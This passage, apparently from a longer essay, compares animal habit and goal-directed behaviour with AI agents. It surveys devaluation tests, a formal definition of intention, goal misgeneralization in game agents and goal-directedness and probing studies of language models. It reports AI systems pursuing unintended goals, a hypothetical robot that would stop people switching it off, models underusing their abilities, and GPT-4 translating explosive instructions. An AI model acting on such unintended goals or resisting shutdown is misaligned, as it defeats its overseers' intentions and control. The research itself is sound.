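In contingency degradation, the food keeps its value but pressing no longer affects whether it arrives. Suppose an animal receives food with probability 0.5 in any minute when it presses, and never in a minute when it doesn't. The contingency is P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the experimenter now delivers food with probability 0.5 whether or not the animal presses, the contingency falls to zero. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals then become less likely to perform the action, which suggests that they keep track of its effect. This evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from a devaluation test, because the animals are still receiving food and can learn from it.

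In a harsher variant, the action prevents the reward. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal because food always followed it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, so the pecking died out, and when food followed the signal again, the pecking resumed. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Its behaviour responded to whether food arrived but never adjusted to the fact that its own pecking kept the food away.

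### Two butterflies and two cartoons

Factors other than the amount of training also matter. In *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) tested 42 children aged three and four on a touchscreen. Touching a red or a green butterfly between one and five times started a clip from one of two cartoons. In one group, 21 children saw both butterflies together and could choose between them. The other 21 saw one butterfly at a time. Both groups earned about ten clips from each cartoon.

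The researchers then played three clips from one cartoon five times to make the children tire of it. For the next minute, both butterflies were on the screen but neither did anything. The children trained with a choice clearly preferred the butterfly that had brought the other cartoon (p = 0.001). Those trained with one butterfly at a time touched both at similar rates. The difference between the groups was less certain (p = 0.044).

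The children who had only ever seen one butterfly touched the one for the fresher cartoon about as often as the other group did, 0.32 times a second against 0.35. This suggests that the unfamiliar sight of two butterflies didn't confuse them. Another possible explanation is that children with a choice could learn that a butterfly's cartoon came when they touched it and didn't come when they touched the other. The remaining children never had that comparison.

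An agent is in a similar position if it learns from records in which administrators make a backup before every change. The records never show what happens after someone skips the backup.

### Cached and recomputed values

Klossek and colleagues also describe a computational account of these results, which Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005. One system stores a single number for each action, its cached value, and updates it after each reward r:

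Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Another system stores what each action leads to and works out its value when it has to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(o|a) V(o)

Here P(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and V(o) is the outcome's current value. In this account, the system with the more certain prediction controls the behaviour. Simple tasks and long training favour the cached values.

Suppose one action yields food worth 10 with probability 0.8, and another yields juice worth 6 for certain. After enough training, both systems value the food action at 8 and the juice action at 6, so both choose food.

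| Situation | Cached values (food action, juice action) | Recomputed values (food action, juice action) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| The food becomes worthless | 8, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Food arrives with probability 0.8 whatever the animal does | 8, 6 | 8, 14 |

When the food becomes worthless, the system with cached values keeps choosing it, while the one that recomputes values switches to juice. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* explains that this kind of cached learning discards information about specific outcomes, so the stored value of 8 includes no record that it came from food. In the last row, which shows contingency degradation, an animal that takes the juice now gets the free food as well, so taking the juice is worth 6 + 8 = 14.

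With feedback, the cached system would soon adjust to the change. If α is 0.1, three worthless meals reduce its value for the food action from 8 to 8 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.8, which is below the value for juice. In a test that allowed those three meals, a habit could easily look like goal-directed action.

With software, researchers can completely rule out learning during the test. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, researchers trained a simulated animal, stopped all its learning, and then compared its behaviour with and without devaluation. A language model with fixed parameters can still adjust within a session because earlier results stay in its input, so a tester also has to keep reports of the changed outcome out of the log.

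### Why a failed test is hard to interpret

Habits aren't always permanent. Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, trained rats until devaluing their food no longer affected how much they pressed a lever. Some rats then had a single session in which the lever delivered a different food from usual. Afterwards, devaluing the original food affected their pressing again. They had probably kept their knowledge of what the lever did, even while it had no visible influence on their behaviour.

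Habits of this kind are hard to create in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) say they knew of only one published experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation, and that they failed five times to produce the effect themselves. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, but the students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing for that wrist. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with contingency tests in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

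Even someone who goes on pressing may not have a strong habit. De Wit and colleagues point out that weak control by goals would produce the same result. A student might also go on pressing because they doubt that the wrist is safe, so the researchers asked about this afterwards.

The experimenter may also have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that press for sugar water while hungry. When the rats are thirsty instead, their pressing changes only if they have already had a chance to drink the sugar water while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the pressing was a habit.

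### What an agent would do if the outcome were certain

A tester can also make an outcome certain instead of worthless. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

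The formal version assumes a causal model of the situation, with utilities U that measure how good each result is for the agent. An agent with policy π intentionally causes outcomes O in circumstances e if there is an alternative policy π̂ and a set of outcomes Y, which includes O, such that

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(Y_π|W)]

The left side is the utility the agent can expect from π. The right side is what it could expect from π̂ if, in the circumstances W, every outcome in Y turned out as it would have under π. For the outcomes in O, those circumstances must include e. Y and W must also be minimal, so the inequality would fail if anything were removed from them.

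In the backup agent's case, if a restorable copy is worth 10 and running the tool subtracts 1, running it gives 10 − 1 = 9. If the copy would exist anyway, not running the tool would give 10. Since 9 ≤ 10, the agent intends the copy. If only the slight warming of the disk would happen anyway, not running the tool would give 0, so the agent does not intend the warming. A set containing both the copy and the warming would satisfy the inequality, but it isn't minimal.

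The condition on W excludes lucky outcomes. If the storage provider makes its own copy every Sunday regardless of what the agent does, the agent does not intentionally cause a copy to exist on Sundays. Necessary means count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and if people might switch it off first, it intends to stop them.

Observers seldom know an agent's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let M be the environment and Γ(M) the policy the agent adopts in it. The agent intends the outcomes if

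Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W)

with Y and W again minimal. In words, the agent behaves differently once the outcomes will happen anyway.

The two definitions agree if the agent always chooses an optimal policy and switches policies only when it gains by switching. Suppose the agent did not intend the outcomes but switches from π to π̂ when they are fixed. By the formal definition, π was worth more than π̂ with the outcomes fixed. Fixing the outcomes as π would produce them does not change π's value, so the agent has switched to a worse policy, which an optimal agent would not do.

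### Coins, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When experimenters put the coin in front of an agent trained on ordinary levels, the agent still ran to the end. Under the definition, it had not intended to get the coin, so this was a case of goal misgeneralization. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin at the start, so under the definition it had intended to get the coin.

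The researchers also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat the problem alone. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. In another trial, the researchers told the model to make the user say "banana". The model hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but it kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

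These are single demonstrations, without rates or repeated trials. A change in a prompt can also have effects unrelated to making an outcome certain. In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

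Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4's refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made avoiding harm more important relative to being helpful. We cannot tell from the refusal which explanation is right.

The ambulance example needs a control for the same reason. If GPT-4 also recommended aspirin when the user said an ambulance had just driven past the house, it would be reacting to the word "ambulance" rather than to the fact that help was coming.

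### Stated preferences as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' stated preferences between outcomes affect how well the models work. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies. Each model's choices were very consistent. A ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average.

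The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the 8,400 resulting pairs without knowing which outcome went with which text. Other experiments changed the instructions instead of the outcome.

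| Difference between the two prompts | Average win rate of the first version | Clear gains, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| With or without an appeal to make an effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to quality. An appeal for effort did improve the work, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could notice. Descriptions of consequences could also affect quality. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no outcome.

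Unlike the rats in a devaluation test, which had learned to press for a particular food, the models had not learned to write essays in order to save lives abroad. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. But the result is a good reason not to infer motives from stated preferences. The backup agent might consistently rank "the customer's records are safe" above "the customer's records are lost" and still run the backup tool without regard to whether the records are safe.

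### Three changes to the backup

The first three variations on the backup example closely match these tests. A scratch database makes the outcome worthless, as in devaluation. An empty backup file removes the action's effect. An existing good copy makes the outcome certain, as in the definition by Ward and colleagues.

In each case, the value of running the backup tool is

[P(copy | backup) − P(copy | no backup)] × q × L − c

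where "copy" means a restorable copy, q is the probability that the change fails, L is the loss if nobody can restore the data and c is the cost of running the tool. Let q = 0.02, L = 500 and c = 1.

| Situation | Calculation | Value of running the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | (1 − 0) × 0.02 × 500 − 1 | 9 |
| Worthless data | (1 − 0) × 0.02 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Tool writes empty files | (0 − 0) × 0.02 × 500 − 1 | −1 |
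| Good copy already exists | (1 − 1) × 0.02 × 500 − 1 | −1 |

An agent with a cached value of 9 runs the tool in all three variations, while one that recomputes the value stops running it. When the tool is broken, skipping it is not enough, because the change has an expected loss of 0.02 × 500 = 10. An agent that skips the backup and makes the change anyway has noticed that the tool doesn't work but has not protected the data.

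The animal experiments suggest how to run such a test fairly. The agent should read in a document that the database contains random values before anyone requests a change, just as the rats acquired their aversion away from the lever. The test also needs a control in which the document describes a different database as worthless, which corresponds to the rats with an aversion to the free food. Suppose the agent skips the backup in 17 of 20 runs when its own database is worthless. If it skips the backup in only 2 of 20 control runs, it is using the information about its own database. If it does so in 15, the word "worthless" probably leads it to skip the backup regardless of which database the word describes.

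An agent may back up a scratch database out of caution when the backup takes little effort. A better test would give the agent a choice like the one between two butterflies. It would have time to back up only one of two databases before both are changed, and would learn before choosing that the one it usually picks is worthless, so caution would no longer be a reason to stick to its routine.

### Knowledge of the purpose or sensitivity to the outcome

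A thermostat passes a simple version of these tests. If the sun warms the room, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by the behavioural definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and think it fits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent. Passing one test therefore shows only that a system's behaviour is sensitive to an outcome, not that the system knows a purpose.

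The rats adjusted their pressing to a new fact about the food without having experienced the two together, which a thermostat can't do. Shea (2008) treats such immediate sensitivity to devaluation as evidence that a system encodes the link between action and outcome. The system in the numerical example can't respond this way, because its cached value of 8 would have to change first.

However, an immediate change in behaviour is weaker evidence for a trained policy than for a rat, because the policy's input can include the news that a database is worthless, and training may have strengthened a separate response to that news. "If the data are scratch data, skip the backup" would then be a habit like any other, triggered by a more complicated stimulus. Heyes and Dickinson make a similar point about evolution. Behaviour that is well adapted to an animal's usual circumstances will look rational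 in them whatever produces it, so experimenters have to create circumstances in which the usual connections no longer hold. It is hard to know which circumstances are unusual for a language model, because its training text may describe most of the situations a tester would think of.

Combining the variations makes it easier to detect a policy that is only a collection of separate habits. Suppose the tool writes empty files, but a current, restorable copy already exists. An agent that has learned to stop at an empty file will stop here too, whereas one that tracks whether the data can be restored can rely on the existing copy and make the change. If that copy is of last year's database, the second agent should hold the change. Because each added fact reverses the right answer, a policy made of habits would need another habit for each combination. An agent that uses the purpose needs only to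 work out again whether the data can be restored.

An agent that kept giving the right response could reasonably be said to know that backups are for restoring data, at least in the sense that the rats knew the lever brought food. This would not necessarily be practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, and the agent might still have no information about what customers would lose without their records.

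## Which goal a policy pursues in new situations, and what its network represents

A devaluation test shows only whether an agent was pursuing the outcome the tester changed. For example, a backup agent that carries on after its tool has written an empty file is not pursuing restorable copies, but may be pursuing something else, such as a complete log. To find out what else a policy might be pursuing, researchers have put trained agents in situations where several possible goals require different behaviour. More recently, they have also looked for goals and plans inside the networks.

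### Two rewards that agree in training

A backup agent that checks only a file's size earns the same reward as one that aims to make restorable copies, as long as every large file in training is intact.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition of goal misgeneralization that covers such cases. Let R be the intended reward, E the training environments and E′ the new ones, and let π^R be a policy that maximises R. A policy π misgeneralizes if there is a different reward R′ such that

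in E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R
in E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ and π^R differ

In training, the policy behaves as if it were maximising either R or R′, but in the new environments it behaves as if it were maximising only R′. This can happen even if the designers specified R perfectly, because the training environments did not favour pursuing R over R′.

### Coins, corners and surplus keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced several cases of goal misgeneralization by modifying video games. In training, their CoinRun agents earned 10 points for each coin and nothing for anything else, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents ran past it.

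Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps. The trained agent apparently picked up most of its coins because they were in its way. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

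In another modified game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Their game of keys and chests is closer to a procedure, since one step serves the next. Each key opens one chest, and the agent scores only by opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

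*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described a wider range of cases. In one, the language model Gopher learned its task from examples in the prompt, without any reward.

| System | Conditions in training | What changed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters | Games of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Games of 200 steps, in which it often destroyed all the monsters | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
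| Agent that chops trees and learns as it goes | It chopped too badly to run out of trees | It became good at chopping | Cut down nearly all the trees, and learned to spare some only much later |
| Agent that must visit coloured spheres in an unknown order | A partner visited them in the right order | The partner used a wrong order | Followed the partner and collected penalties |
| Gopher, with 280 billion parameters | Ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers | Sums with no unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering |

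Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples give little idea of how common it is. The agent with the spheres is an exception, because another team had built it for a different purpose. Its input included its past rewards, which indicated that its partner was leading it astray, but it still did much worse than an agent moving at random.

Shah and colleagues are less sure about InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The people who rated its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the fault was in the reward.

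### How much variety training needs

In CoinRun, the failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Such a small share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a new version of the keys game and two maze games, and varied the share of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals require different behaviour. With standard training, agents in the keys game and one of the mazes kept misgeneralizing until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the other maze, 1 per cent was enough.

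Training levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose scores on each level lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ on a fraction α of the levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the levels where the goals agree and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best score, and α ≤ ε, it can stop at this policy. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, for example, an agent could fail completely on every level that distinguishes the goals and still count as well trained.

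Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating training on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is far from the corner, so training keeps selecting those levels. If the policy's regret is at most ε on every level, its average regret is also at most ε on any new mixture of the same levels.

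In the experiments, this approach made misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it. One version did worse than standard training in the keys game because it estimated the best possible score badly. The approach also requires designers to create the unusual levels and score them correctly. Training a backup agent this way would require examples of corrupt copies and overwritten files, and a scoring program that recognised them.

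Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared recordings from the new levels with the training data and derived two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The algorithm could not determine from the training data which reward the designers had meant, so a person had to choose. The agent then trained on the chosen reward and got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

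### Competence without the intended purpose

An observer who sees the mouse only in training might start out thinking it equally likely to be pursuing the cheese or the corner. Each success is equally probable on either hypothesis, so even after a thousand successes, the probability that the mouse is pursuing the cheese is still 50 per cent. Kripke's argument that finite behaviour fits many rules has a similar structure, but this observer can decide between the two hypotheses by moving the cheese.

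The mouse still finds its way through mazes it has never seen. The goal of reaching the corner explains its turns and predicts the next ones, whereas the designers' intended goal of getting the cheese predicts them wrongly. A policy can therefore have an aim other than the one its designers intended, and its competence in training is no evidence that it knows their intended purpose.

The mouse's behaviour shows which outcome its policy pursues more clearly than it shows what information its network contains. The network might represent where the cheese is even though the mouse ignores it and goes to the corner, just as the agent with the spheres had its penalties in its input and followed its partner anyway.

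### An aim or a set of local responses

The policy may not be aiming for the corner. It might have learned only responses to its immediate surroundings, such as moving right and jumping over obstacles, which happen to take it to the end of a level. The definition that Shah and colleagues use doesn't exclude this, because it requires the system to do some task well in the new situation but not to represent a goal internally.

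Local responses would explain the CoinRun results quite well. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent trying to reach the wall would have stopped there. The researchers describe its goal as moving right, but such a goal is hard to distinguish from a habit of moving right while dodging obstacles. The attempts to reach the keys on display also look more like attraction to the image of a key than a plan to own more keys.

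The mouse's behavior is harder to explain in this way. In a maze with dead ends, a mouse following a rule such as "go up or right whenever possible" soon gets stuck, and the route to the top right corner may first lead down or left. Whether a turn is correct depends on where the passage goes later. A response that accounted for this would depend on the layout of the whole maze and would amount to finding a route to the corner.

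Langosco and colleagues also suggest a way to compare the explanations numerically. For an observed path τ, they calculate

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

The first sum is over possible goals R, and the second is over "devices" d, which are policies described without any goal. η is the probability of each goal or device before anyone has seen the path. If the path is more probable under the first sum, the policy counts as goal-directed. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that got stuck after the starting point had moved had a probability of 0.07. The researchers generated these paths to check the measure, so the numbers don't show what the video-game agents were doing. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

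Broader evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, with either one goal or two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 24 objects, some with shapes or colours that no agent had met in training, and so 276 pairs. For each agent, the researchers tried to explain its choices by giving every object a score, with

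P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the data. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. If each pair had triggered its own unrelated response, scores fitted to other pairs could not have predicted the choice. But attractions of varying strength to certain shapes and colours would produce equally orderly choices, so the result does not show that the agents represented an outcome and worked out how to reach it.

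An agent's preferences are difficult to predict from its reward alone. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. However, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. An agent retrained for a new task may therefore still partly pursue its old goal.

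### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A tester can tell a language model what the goal is and measure how fully the model pursues it. A low score on the task is not enough to show a lack of effort, because the model may simply be unable to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare each model with what it could achieve by making full use of its own abilities:

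GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and full use of the model's abilities would produce one 18 centimetres high. If the model actually built a tower 17.1 centimetres high, its goal-directedness would be (17.1 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.7.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each model attempted each task 30 times with each number of blocks. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 0.8 centimetres for one measurement and 0.2 centimetres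 for the average of 16. In other tasks the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, build those towers despite random disturbances, or take the measurements as well. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it on the parts of each task separately, then simulated the result of the whole task if it did each part as well as it had separately.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what it could have achieved.

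These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. A model with a low score may therefore have been pursuing a competing goal rather than lacking one.

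*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its internal activity. The model saw a grid drawn in text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Some grids contained a key, as in the game that Langosco and colleagues used.

| Grid | Result |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | Reached the goal in 100% of runs |
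| The key is there, but there is no door | Picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its mistaken moves, 75% were towards the key |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | Picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

The preference in the last row required no extra moves, so it is weak evidence of a misplaced goal. The detours in the second row are stronger evidence. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. But it left the useless key alone in 83 per cent of runs, whereas the agent trained only on keys and chests routinely collected surplus keys. Most of the time, the language model apparently took the key only if doing so served the goal.

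### Reading information from a network

Probes can help to find out what a network represents when it makes such a choice. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activity g. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. To train it, researchers run the network on many inputs, record g together with the correct answer, and adjust the weights w_k until the probe usually gets the answer right. They then test it on new inputs. Suppose the activity is (2, −1), and the weights are (1, 0) for "empty file" and (0, 1) for "full file". The scores are 2 and −1, so the probe answers "empty file".

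A successful probe shows that the information is available in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. The probe may be able to read a file's size, for example, only because the size was part of the input. The probe may also have computed the answer itself from other information. Researchers can partly check for both by training another probe on the raw input and comparing the results. Even if the network did compute the answer, this may have no effect on what it does next.

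The CoinRun agent, for example, has both a policy and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate in much the same way as the baseline b. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, but the policy took the agent through the wall and away from it. Someone who knew only the critic's estimate would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

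To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Even if the behaviour does change, the network may not represent its action as a way of achieving the goal. For example, a backup agent's activity might carry the information that the data must stay restorable, and this might make the agent more cautious in general, without the network representing any link between making a backup and being able to restore the data.

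### A rough map in a language model

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each grid square from GPT-OSS-20B's activity just before it began writing out its reasoning. Their best probe, itself a small neural network, was right for around 70 per cent of squares, and for 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent on those grids, so the more powerful probe may have inferred some of the contents itself instead of reading them from the activity. On average, the more powerful probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but it often missed walls. Accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had written out its reasoning, perhaps because the activity by then mainly represented the next move.

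The researchers then checked the model's moves against the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5 per cent were the best moves on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but some mistakes would be correct even on a randomly wrong map, especially in an open grid, where two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The moves were also correct slightly more often on the real grid, at about 87 per cent, than on the decoded map.

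Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. But routes often run straight for several squares, so random guessing is easy to beat.

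Finally, the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions in the text where the probes had read the map, did not reliably change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers together, either at the symbols of the grid or just before the model stated its move. The model usually reaches the goal, so it must use the goal's position somehow, but it may not use the copy that the probes found.

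### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence that a network uses what the probes found. The researchers studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a simulator of the game for trying out moves. It learned from 250 million moves, and it performs three rounds of computation before each move. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

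Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers for each were up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers knew the correct one only after the game had ended. A probe that used the 32 numbers for a single square had 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself, but it did far better than probes that received the board directly.

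The researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes for the player and the boxes, leading to the targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some games the network started with a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. These examples were selected, but a measurement over 1,000 games supports them. The researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded routes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

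To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activity at a particular square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could. The agent normally chose the short path. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short path and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained probes.

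| Layer changed | Player's path: trained probe | Player's path: untrained probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights also redirected the player fairly often, and their success varied greatly from one set to another, so the clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where random weights hardly ever worked. The trained weights can't have worked just by disrupting the network, because the agent still had to get the boxes onto their targets by the changed route.

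Bush and colleagues also examined the network at intervals during its first 50 million training moves. The more accurately probes could read the routes, the more additional puzzles the network solved when it had extra time before its first move. One would expect this if the network uses the time to improve its plan.

These results show that a policy trained only by reward can learn to represent its future steps and their effects, and to act on those representations. They do not show that the policy plans for what its designers want, because a network could plan equally well for the wrong goal, such as reaching a corner where the cheese used to be.

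### Representing a step as serving the goal

Representing a goal and using that representation is different from representing a step as serving that goal. The studies differ in how much they establish about whether a network does each.

| Study | Does the network represent the goal? | Does it use the representation? | Does it represent a step as serving the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The critic values the end wall, not the coin | The policy does not follow the critic | Not tested |
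| Shah and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Brown and Young, Everitt and colleagues | Not tested, since they measured only behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |
| Arghal and colleagues | Yes, its approximate position | Not established for the information that the probes read | Not established |
| Bush and colleagues | Not tested separately, though it represents routes to the targets | Yes, for the routes | Suggested by routes that start from targets and change when blocked |

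The Sokoban network comes closest to representing a step as serving a goal, because it seems to keep or reject a push depending on whether the push helps get a box to a target. A more direct test would be to find the activity that marks a square as a target and change it so that the network processed the square as ordinary floor. If the network represents certain pushes as the way to get a box to that target, the route made up of those pushes should disappear or lead to a different target. Routes to the other targets should change only where necessary. If all the routes became disorderly, the change would only have disrupted the network's processing in general.

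Researchers could test a backup agent in a similar way. Suppose a probe finds activity that encodes whether a restorable copy of the orders table already exists. The researchers switch this from false to true without changing the agent's input. An agent that represents the backup as a means of keeping the orders table restorable should now skip that backup but still back up the customer table. If it skips both, the change has probably weakened its general tendency to make backups. If it skips neither, the agent does not use this information when deciding whether to make a backup.

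## Whether a model can say what its behaviour is for

Engineers can't tell from a language model's answers alone whether it runs the backup tool in order to keep data restorable. If asked, the model would very probably say that the copy lets someone restore the data if the change fails. That is correct, but an agent that goes ahead with the change when the backup file is empty could give the same answer as easily as one that stops.

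### Four sources of the same answer

The answer may come from general knowledge, in which case another model that had never touched the company's database would say the same.

An agent can also infer a purpose from its own output. For example, it can read in its log that it made a backup before every change and work out a likely reason, as an engineer with the same log would.

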